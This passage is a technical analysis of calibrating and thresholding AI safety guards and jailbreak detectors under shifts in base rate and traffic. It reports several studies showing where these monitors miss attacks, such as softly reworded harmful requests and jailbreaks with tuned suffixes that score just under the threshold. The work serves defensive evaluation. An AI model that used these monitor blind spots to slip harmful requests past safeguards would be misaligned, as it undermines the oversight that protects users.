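| WildGuard | 99.5% | 199 | 33.8% → 58.7% | 6.3% → 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 90 | 13.7% → 39.4% | 30.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 9.5 | 13.9% → 28.3% | 8.8% → 4.5% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 3.1 | 9.0% → 14.8% | 68.1% → 65.1% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | 15.7% → 17.6% | 59.4% → 58.5% |
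| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 0.4 | 30.2% → 15.6% | 50.5% → 58.7% |

Every guard whose odds of harm went up became less well calibrated on the mostly benign set and better calibrated on the harmful one. Aegis Defensive, whose odds went down, showed the opposite pattern. A guard that called everything unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of 69% on OpenAI's set, not far above WildGuard's 58.7%.

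Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration works well for requests, because it reduced the average ECE of five of the six guards. But two of their seven request datasets contain only harmful requests, and on those, raising every score tends to reduce ECE. On the other five datasets, contextual calibration increases Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 20.7% to 22.0% and Llama Guard 3's from 19.2% to 19.9%. The apparent benefit for these two guards therefore came from the datasets with only harmful requests, which are very unlike ordinary traffic.

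### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, replaced the blank input with real ones. The deployer runs the guard on a batch of unlabelled requests and averages its probabilities for each label. It then divides each request's probabilities by these averages and rescales them. If m is the batch's average harm score, then:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-m}{m}$$

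If 1% of a batch is harmful and the guard is well calibrated, m is 0.01 and the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 99. A request with a 1% chance of being harmful then gets a new score of 0.5. At a base rate of 0.1%, the multiplier is 999. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores therefore flags every request whose original score was above the batch average. The number flagged depends on the traffic, since a few very high scores can raise the average above nearly all the others, but it has little to do with how many requests are harmful.

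Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 13 language tasks where no label is very rare, such as judging a review's sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. The method raised one model's average accuracy from 66% to 74%, and about ten unlabelled examples were enough for good results. But if 0.1% of live requests are harmful, a sample of ten would almost never include one.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE on requests for all six guard models that Liu and colleagues tested. On HarmBench, where every request is harmful, WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 30.6% because the correction lowered scores that were rightly high. Liu and colleagues suspect that label shift is responsible, which fits the formula, because the method treats any imbalance between the labels as bias.

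*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) acknowledges that the assumption of equally common labels is false in many realistic cases. Zhou and colleagues describe a version with adjustable strength, where zero means no correction. But choosing the strength requires labelled data, and a deployer who has such data can estimate the base rate and correct for it directly.

On unfamiliar inputs, Pham and colleagues found a lower average ECE with contextual calibration (15.3%) than with temperature scaling (18.5%). Their method reached 7.9% by changing the guard's training. It shows the guard the same case in several forms, such as a request and an agent's log, and penalises confidence that exceeds the average probability given to the correct label in the other forms. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to differently worded versions of a text, and reports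 that its "skew-aware" method reduced ECE by 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models. Two other variants helped Llama Guard 3 1B much less. Its ECE was 28.3% before training, 26.2% with the variant based on the mean and 28.5% with the one based on the median.

### Which rules need calibrated scores

A perfectly calibrated guard can be useless. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a guard that scores every request 0.001 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

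Temperature scaling doesn't change how a guard ranks requests, so a threshold set from a quantile of benign scores flags the same requests before and after scaling. If 0.1% of benign requests score above 0.99, then after scaling with T = 3 the same 0.1% score above 0.82. Contextual calibration also keeps the order, since it multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it does harm only when deployers keep a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Batch calibration keeps the order only within a batch, because the multiplier depends on the batch's average, so the same request could get a higher score on a quiet day than during an attack.

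| Rule | Does it need calibrated scores? |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Yes, if the threshold comes from the cost formula. No, if the deployer compares measured error rates at several thresholds. |
| False-positive budget | No. It needs a sample of benign scores. |
| Precision floor | No, if reviewers check a sample of flags. Yes, if the deployer estimates precision by averaging the scores of flagged requests. |
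| Review capacity | No. It uses only the ranking. |
| Highest F1 | No, if the deployer tries each threshold on labelled data. Yes, if it uses the shortcut of half the best F1. |

As Flores and colleagues noted, even the cost formula works with inaccurate scores if they put requests on the correct side of the threshold. A deployer with a threshold of 1% can test this by labelling requests that score close to 0.01, and can ignore any miscalibration between 0.5 and 0.99. The test still requires many labels. If 10 of 1,000 such requests turn out to be harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so flagging could break even when a miss is as bad as anywhere from about 55 to 200 false alarms.

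## Correcting scores for a different base rate

A guard whose scores are perfectly calibrated on a balanced benchmark will overstate the chance of harm in live traffic, where far fewer of the requests with any given score are harmful. If only the base rate has changed, the deployer can correct each score with one multiplication.

### Multiplying the odds

Label shift leaves each kind of request looking as it did on the benchmark, so a score's likelihood ratio (how much more common it is among harmful requests than among benign ones) is the same in both places. On a benchmark with base rate π₀, the odds that a request with that score is harmful are the likelihood ratio times π₀/(1 − π₀). In live traffic with base rate π, they are the same likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). Dividing the second by the first removes the likelihood ratio. If s is the score calibrated on the benchmark and s′ is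 the corrected score, then:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derived the correction for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), where they described it as already well known.

On a balanced benchmark the prior odds are 1, so moving to a base rate of 0.1% divides the odds for every score by 999. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, which become 19/999, or a 1.9% chance that the request is harmful. A request needs an uncorrected score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

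| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Chance of harm at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

At a low base rate, most of the useful differences are between nearly identical scores, so rounding matters. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) notes that the commercial classifier Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. A rounded 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which at a 0.1% base rate means a 6% to 17% chance of harm. The next possible value is 1.00, which no base-rate correction can change.

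π₀ is the base rate at which the scores are calibrated. If that were 7%, as in ToxicChat, a score of 0.95 would mean a 20% chance of harm in live traffic, not 1.9%. Flores and colleagues split the correction into two steps, which helps to keep this straight. They first divide out the source's prior odds, which leaves a score for a balanced population, and then multiply by the prior odds of the deployment. A company with a public demo and an internal assistant could store the balanced score once and apply a different base rate to each product.

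### Which thresholds have to move

Correcting the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a threshold of 0.01 on the corrected scores flags the same requests as a threshold of 0.91 on the original ones. A deployer who mistakenly did both, by applying the 0.91 threshold to the corrected scores, would flag only requests with an original score above 0.9999.

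Some rules give a different threshold when the base rate changes. The table shows each rule applied to the three earlier thresholds, which catch 97%, 90% and 60% of harmful requests and flag 6%, 2% and 0.06% of benign ones.

| Rule | Choice at a 50% base rate | Choice at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, a miss being as bad as 100 false alarms | Low | Middle |
| Precision of at least 50% | Low | High |
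| Highest F1 | Low | High |
| False-positive budget of 2% | Middle | Middle |
| At most 5,000 flags per million requests | None of the three | High |

The false-positive budget is the exception because it depends only on how benign requests score. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove in a short lemma that label shift leaves a fixed classifier's error rates unchanged. (The threshold's numerical value still has to change if the deployer corrects the scores. A budget threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.019, and a deployer who left it at 0.95 would flag almost nothing.)

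The cost threshold can change greatly with the base rate, which is a good reason to prefer a false-positive budget when the base rate is uncertain. With the same 100-to-1 costs, the threshold on the balanced scale is 0.50 if 1% of requests are harmful and 0.99 if 0.01% are. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier then has to be calibrated over the whole range where the threshold might fall. For a guard, that range includes very high scores, where benchmarks have few benign examples for checking calibration.

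### Estimating the deployment base rate

The correction requires π, which a deployer rarely knows. There are several ways to estimate it, mostly from unlabelled traffic.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate formula | The guard's two error rates and its live flag rate | Small errors in the false-positive rate |
| Black-box shift estimation | A labelled source set and the guard's labels on live traffic | Categories that the guard confuses |
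| Expectation-maximisation | Calibrated scores, their source base rate and unlabelled live scores | Miscalibration |
| Logit shift | A labelled random sample of live traffic | Too few harmful examples |

The flag-rate formula starts from the fact that flags come from harmful and benign requests. The flag rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

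Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The hypothetical guard flags 2.088% of traffic, so the estimate is 0.088/88, or 0.1%. The rates in the formula have to count the same thing. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on a language model that judges transaction agents, used the formula to illustrate that such a judge might undercount failures by a factor of three to six. The paper calls this only a rough illustration, because its true-positive rate of about 20% counted patterns of failure while the flag rate counted turns of conversation.

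Black-box shift estimation, from Lipton and colleagues' 2018 paper, extends the idea to several categories, such as malware, fraud and benign. The deployer uses labelled source data to measure how often the guard gives each label to items of each true category, then counts the guard's labels on live traffic and solves a set of linear equations for the shares of the true categories. With two categories, this is the flag-rate formula. The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only the measured rates. But if the guard can't distinguish malware from fraud, the equations have no unique solution, and if it can barely distinguish them, small sampling errors produce large errors in the estimates. The paper's bound on the error has one part that shrinks with more live traffic and another that shrinks only with more labelled source data. A deployer with a million requests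 a day will nearly always be short of labelled data.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the new base rate from the live scores. Saerens and colleagues start with the source base rate as their estimate, correct every live score for it, and take the average corrected score as the next estimate. They repeat this, always correcting the original scores, until the estimate stops changing. If the scores are calibrated, this finds the base rate that makes the live scores most likely, at least locally.

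EM can converge slowly when harm is rare. Suppose the hypothetical guard gives only two scores, both calibrated on a balanced benchmark: 0.978 for flagged requests and 0.093 for the rest. If the true base rate is 0.1%, the estimate starts at 50% and falls to 11.1%, 3.0%, 1.5% and 1.0% over the first four rounds. After five rounds it is 0.76%, and after ten it is still 0.36%. Saerens and colleagues found five rounds sufficient, but no class in their simulations was rarer than 10%. In this example, a deployer who followed them and stopped after five would overestimate the base rate more than sevenfold.

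The logit shift adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score and needs labels from live traffic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, choose the constant so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in a labelled pilot sample. The label-shift correction also adds a constant to the log-odds (about −6.9 when the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%), but with the logit shift the deployer doesn't need to know the source base rate, because the constant is fitted to the pilot. If a pilot of 10,000 requests contains about ten harmful ones, chance could put the corrected odds off by a factor of nearly two. A pilot with no harmful requests would push every score to zero.

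### Why these estimates break down for rare harm

The flag-rate formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, and for a guard these two numbers are nearly equal. If a guard flags 2.1% of live traffic and catches 90% of harmful requests, the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate the deployer assumes.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
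|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.23% |
| 2.0% | 0.11% |
| 2.2% | −0.11% |

The true-positive rate hardly matters. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the middle estimate would rise only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

To estimate a base rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the deployer would need about 390,000 labelled benign requests to measure the false-positive rate, even if the flag rate were known exactly. Labelling a random sample of live traffic and counting the harmful requests would give the same precision with about 15,000 labels, without assuming label shift. The formula requires far fewer labels at a stricter threshold, where false positives are less common. At the high threshold, which flags 0.06% of benign requests, about 26,000 benign labels would be enough. The deployer can use that threshold to estimate the base rate and still block requests at a different one.

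This problem arose in a well-known survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, which Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues reanalysed in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020). Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The initial estimate of the test's false-positive rate came from 371 known negative samples, three of which tested positive. The formula gives a prevalence of about 0.8%, but nearly all the 95% confidence intervals in the paper included zero. If the test had wrongly flagged six of the 371 samples instead of three, the estimated prevalence would have been negative.

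People often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, did this when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any observed match rate below 3.2% was corrected to zero. The study resampled both error rates to calculate its confidence intervals. This is sensible because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 9%.

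A deployer can reasonably report a negative estimate as zero for a single day, but should keep the negative values when averaging many days. Replacing them with zero biases the average upward, because it reduces the chance errors that push estimates down but not those that push them up. In medical simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that cutting estimates off at zero was the main reason they came out too high when prevalence was at most 5% and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of healthy people. Without the cut-off, the bias was always below 0.2 percentage points. A bias of 0.2 points is negligible for an epidemic but would be twice the base rate in the running example.

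A guard that flags nothing gives no information about the base rate. *Catching One in Five* reports a batch in which the judge raised no flags, and notes that multiplying zero by a correction factor cannot produce an estimate. The batch might have contained no failures, or the judge might have been unable to detect them.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The company samples risky-looking content more heavily, has a language model label the sample, and gives each item a weight that cancels the extra sampling. This raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The estimate doesn't assume label shift, because the labels come from current traffic. Dobi and colleagues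 still have to watch the labelling model's own false positives, and they apply the flag-rate correction when its false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. (For the hypothetical guard, the false-positive rate is 96% of the flag rate.)

Weighted sampling is less reliable for counting the harm a guard misses. Suppose reviewers label one in ten of the hypothetical guard's flags and one in a thousand of the other requests, about 3,070 labels a day. On nine days out of ten, they will find no harmful requests among those the guard didn't flag, and the estimated base rate will be about 0.09%. On the remaining day, they will probably find one, which counts as a thousand, and the estimate will jump to 0.19%. The estimates are right on average, but a single day's figure could easily mislead.

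### Tests of the corrections

Iqbal and colleagues ran the closest test to a guard's situation. They studied typed decision models, which return probabilities over a list of options that the caller supplies. Because these models have no training base rate for the caller's task, there is no obvious π₀. In its place, they used an "implicit prior", the model's average prediction on a development set, which needs no labels. They resampled the test sets of five datasets to create 50 class mixes and ran EM on each.

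For Jev, the correction reduced the average expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on sentences from financial news and by 1.8 points on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. The error was worst on HateXplain, where the correction lowered it only from 27.1% to 25.4%, while recalibrating on labelled data before running EM lowered it to 7.1%. Most of Jev's error was present before the classes shifted, and a base-rate correction isn't designed to remove that error.

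Using the true source base rate increased the error. On financial news, Jev's error under shift was 10.7% without correction, 8.9% with the implicit prior and 17.2% with the true one. Iqbal and colleagues explain that EM must start from the base rate implied by the model's own scores. On HateXplain, for example, the three decision models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up only 31% of the posts. If EM starts from 31%, it treats the model's bias as a change in traffic. A deployer could make the same mistake by using the share of harmful items in a guard's training set in the formula.

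The same study tested thresholds that accepted the most confident 80% of predictions on the development set. On average, moderate shift added at most 2.3 percentage points to any model's error rate among accepted predictions. But individual class mixes added up to 22 points for Jev on HateXplain and up to 35 points for a small open model on financial news. A deployer faces one mix at a time, so the average is not very reassuring. These tests did not directly cover rare harm, since the shifts were centred on datasets in which hate speech, for instance, makes up nearly a third of the posts.

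The other tests come from medicine and general classification. Li and colleagues' medical audit used 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. Each of 200 random splits used 31 patients to fit the logit shift, another 31 to set the thresholds, and the remaining 61 to test the result. The system could clear a patient without review or send them to a clinician. With one of the two risk models, the correction cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%, but the system also cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual summary, the share of patients whose true outcome the system had not ruled out, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, because most patients survived and the average mostly reflected them.

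Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share wrongly cleared to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. Li and colleagues show that such a threshold needs at least nine positive cases at their target error rate of 10%, and a set of 31 patients contained about seven on average. At a base rate of 0.1%, someone deploying a guard would have to label about 13,000 random requests to have a 90% chance of finding nine harmful ones. They would then need more labeled requests to fit and test the correction.

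*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) tested an alternative to EM in general image classification. The method accepts the classifier's most confident labels and counts how common each class is among them. It then goes through the remaining images in order of the classifier's confidence, highest first, corrects each prediction using the current count, and adds the resulting label to the count. The table shows the error in the estimated class ratios on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the strongest shift and with 2,500 validation images.

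| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with a correction for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix, a relative of black-box shift estimation | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

The methods' ranking reverses depending on calibration, so a deployer with an uncalibrated guard should probably choose between them by measured error rates. The incremental update also looks unsuitable for very rare harm because it counts each request as either harmful or harmless. Once its running estimate of the base rate reaches 0.1%, a request counts as harmful only if it scores above 0.999 on the balanced scale.

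Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the scores under extreme shift slightly raised accuracy but substantially lowered the average recall across classes. This is expected if the classifier always picks the most probable class. When 0.1% of requests are harmful, a guard that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, and applying a threshold of 0.5 to correct probabilities moves the guard toward flagging nothing. The deployer has to correct the scores and also use a threshold that reflects how much harm a miss does.

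### Attackers and changing topics

All the simulated tests that changed only the mix of classes made label shift true by construction, so Iqbal and colleagues call their results an optimistic case. Lipton and colleagues motivate the assumption with pneumonia: during an outbreak more people have the disease, but it still causes the same symptoms. The assumption may not hold for harmful requests, because attackers can learn about a classifier and change their requests to avoid detection.

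Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and brings 2,000 extra harmful requests a day, of which the hypothetical guard catches only 20%. The true base rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the flag rate rises only to 2.12%, so the formula gives a base rate of 0.14%. The estimate is least accurate when the deployer most needs it, because attackers repeat the jailbreaks that evade the guard.

A change in topics causes the opposite error. If a hospital signs up and its benign questions raise the overall false-positive rate from 2% to 2.2%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.33% even though the true rate is still 0.1%. A deployer who trusted this estimate would lower the cost threshold from 0.91 to about 0.75 on the balanced scale, and the guard would flag even more of the hospital's questions. The threshold for a false-positive budget also has to change when benign scores change, as they often do between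 a benchmark and real prompts.

The full distribution of scores may help distinguish an attack from a new customer, but an unfamiliar benign question and a disguised attack can both receive middling scores. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas at Pinterest, changes in topic and inconsistent labelling cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. When an unexplained rise triggers an alert, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before it accepts that the rise is real.

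The label-shift correction is most trustworthy when the source set comes from the deployer's own recent traffic and the deployer chose the set's share of harmful items, π₀. The deployer then knows π₀, and harmful and harmless requests have had little time to change.

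## Testing a benchmark threshold on real users' prompts

A threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% on curated benign prompts can push it above 5% on benign prompts from real users, even if harmful requests are as common as in the benchmark. This happens when real users' benign prompts tend to score higher than the curated ones.

There are good reasons to expect real users' prompts to score higher than benchmark prompts. A typical, tidy example from Dolly, a widely used set of curated instructions, is a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood. Real users paste in half a document, forget to add a question, or ask for a scene with a murder in it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites a finding that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical noise, and reports that a typo sharply disturbs a model's internal signals at that point, though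 the effect fades over the next few tokens. A detector developed on tidy text may well give prompts like these higher scores.

Even a small rise in benign scores matters, because the threshold is in the tail of the distribution. The table assumes that benign scores follow a bell curve and that live prompts score a little higher on average than curated ones.

| Budget on curated prompts | Live rate if scores are half a standard deviation higher | Live rate if they are one standard deviation higher |
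|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |

Lower false-positive rates grow by a larger factor when harmless prompts' scores rise. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5 and a 0.1% rate by almost 5. The same rise would increase the hypothetical guard's false-positive rate from 2% to 6%. The guard would still catch 900 harmful requests a day, but it would raise about 60,000 false flags instead of 20,000, and its precision would fall from 4.3% to 1.5%.

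Collecting more curated prompts doesn't solve this. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, separate the error from sampling and the error from a shift in benign scores. With budget α and m benign prompts for setting the threshold, their two terms give the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{live}} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \gamma$$

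Here γ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of benign scores in the two settings. A larger sample shrinks the middle term and leaves γ alone. (The bound is too loose for choosing a threshold. With 500 prompts and δ at 5%, the middle term is already six percentage points.)

### Thresholds from curated instructions

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, using jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt at each layer of the model with a bank of 1,600 benign and malicious examples, then scores how far the resulting pattern is from those of benign prompts. This makes MTK especially vulnerable to changes in benign traffic, because a harmless prompt can depart from the usual pattern just by being odd.

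Of the other detectors, GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the directions in which it would push the model's weights) with those of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states. Tehabsim and colleagues added windowed perplexity as a text-only baseline, which measures how unlikely each stretch of the prompt is under a language model.

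They ran all five on four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each combination, they set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both of which contain real users' messages.

On new Dolly prompts, MTK's rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, so a test on curated data would not have revealed a problem. On ToxicChat, its rate was 23.6% on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. If scores followed a bell curve, these rates would correspond to scores rising by roughly half to one standard deviation. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%, and HiddenDetect on Llama-3 exceeded 5% by only 0.2 percentage points.

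Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK caught fewer attacks at the higher threshold. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
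|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK's benchmark result of 96.5% detection at a 5% false-positive rate does not hold on real users' prompts, where detecting that share of attacks means wrongly flagging at least 20% of harmless prompts. When the false-positive rate on real prompts is held to 5%, MTK detects 57% of attacks. It also falls from first place to third. These detection rates measure the share of attack prompts flagged, not the harm prevented. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three gave actionable help.

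### Other explanations for the gap

Two hundred prompts is a small sample for setting a threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, since only ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly push the true rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations were above 9% on ToxicChat. When the researchers set MTK's threshold with ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the false-positive rate was still lower than with Dolly. The source of the prompts therefore mattered, and the small sample can't explain the gap.

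Some of the real prompts labeled benign may have been harmful, and the detectors right to flag them, particularly in WildChat, where the labels come from automatic classifiers. But if MTK's true false-positive rate on Llama-2 were 5%, mislabeling could explain its 20% flag rate on WildChat only if nearly a sixth of the prompts labeled benign were harmful and MTK caught every one. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording also changed the results very little.

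A more serious complication is that MTK's bank of examples includes 300 Dolly prompts, and the linear probe trains on the same bank. Both detectors had learned that text like Dolly is harmless, which lowers Dolly's scores and therefore the threshold. This probably makes their gaps larger than an unfamiliar curated set would. It can't fully explain the gaps, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly and still exceeded the budget on all four models.

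Text guards can have the same problem if the deployer sets the threshold on test data from a dataset the guard was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect with a linear probe for malicious prompts. The probe wrongly flagged about 0.8% of emails from the Enron archive when its training data included other emails from that archive, and 17.4% when Fomin left the archive out of training.

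Fomin repeated this for each benign dataset, training on the others and keeping the threshold at 0.5. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 2.0% of OpenOrca prompts, 4.9% and 7.6% of two other sets, and 17.4% of Enron emails. Dolly was by far the easiest of the five, so a threshold from a more varied curated set might transfer better than Tehabsim and colleagues' did. However, a deployer can't tell from these rates which set would resemble its own traffic.

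### Text guards

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a similar test on four guards that read only text and three detectors of internal signals. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. These thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat log, filtered in the same way. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

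Both sets here consist of real conversations, so overly clean curated prompts aren't the only problem. The logs differ in their mix of languages, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain redaction markers, which few users would type, in place of personal information. The excess is also only 1 to 2.6 percentage points, small enough that harmful prompts that slipped through the filters could account for some of it, though they couldn't for MTK's larger excess.

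Resetting the threshold again reduced detection. Karne tested the guards on 344 harmful requests that a chat model refused when worded bluntly but answered when reworded more softly. The table shows how many of these reached the model unflagged.

| Guard | Missed with the WildChat threshold | Missed with the LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
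| Qwen3Guard 8B | 245 | 330 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 321 | 330 |

The two columns use the same guards and the same harmful requests, and differ only in the public chat log used for the 1% budget. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 47% of these requests with one log and 78% with the other.

That guard's scores also cluster so close to 1 that the threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decided some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its decisions changed from run to run. Thresholds meant to flag 5% and 10% of benign prompts flagged 4.0% and 7.2%. A deployer should check that a guard has enough distinct scores near the intended threshold before promising a false-positive rate.

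A change in format can make a threshold unreliable even when the subject stays the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail on replies from AI agents. A threshold that raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies flagged 15 of 192 replies from new templates with one model and 69 of 192 with another. About one flag would be expected if the new replies had resembled the old ones and each had been independent. They weren't independent, because they came from 24 templates with eight replies each. The 15 flags could have come from as few as two templates, but the 69 must have come from at least nine.

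### High AUROC with little detection

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts keeps the false-positive rate within the limit, but the guard may still catch few attacks. The invented scores below show how this can happen even when the guard ranks attacks well. The 5% false-positive limit puts the threshold at 0.7.

| Score | Benign prompts | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 50 | 0 | 92 |
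| 0.6 to 0.7 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Below 0.6 | 920 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If prompts within a band are in random order, the guard's AUROC is about 0.93 on both attacks. The guard catches 92% of attack Y's prompts but none of attack X's. Attack X's prompts all score higher than most benign ones but just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch all of them, with a false-positive rate of 8%.

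A guard that catches nothing at false-positive rates up to 5% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95, because those rates cover only a twentieth of the ROC curve's width. If it catches nothing at rates up to 1%, its AUROC can be as high as 0.99.

Tehabsim and colleagues' results include a case much like attack X, a family of jailbreaks that add a tuned string of text to the end of a request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11.4% of these attacks at the reset threshold. If the scores of benign and attack prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant catching about 72%.

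MTK caught every one of these attacks at a slightly lower threshold, where the false-positive rate was 7.6% instead of 5.4%. That is a difference of 11 prompts in a test set of 500 benign prompts, so an ordinary sampling error in the threshold could determine whether MTK catches about a tenth of these attacks or all of them. The misses on Llama-3 were more stable, with 0.2% detection and an AUROC of 0.918. On Mistral, the change came at a stricter false-positive budget, with MTK catching 0.2% of the attack family at 1% and all of it at 5%.

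The same pattern was common elsewhere. At a 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model detected less than 20% of attacks in at least one sizeable attack family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks.

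AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, not much better than chance, and MTK had 0.935. But at a 1% budget, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. About half of that 17.1% came from the attack family with the added string. Perplexity caught every attack in that family because the strings look so strange. It would be a poor detector by itself but useful as a second check.

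The text guards Karne tested show a milder version of this. On indirectly worded harmful requests, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 and flagged 54% at its 1% threshold. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59%, even though its AUROC was much lower, at 0.86.

A low detection rate can also mean that the ranking itself is bad. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for the attacks with the added string, so it usually scored them below benign prompts, and moving the threshold wouldn't help. An average over all attacks can hide both kinds of failure, so the two curves are worth looking at separately for each type of attack.

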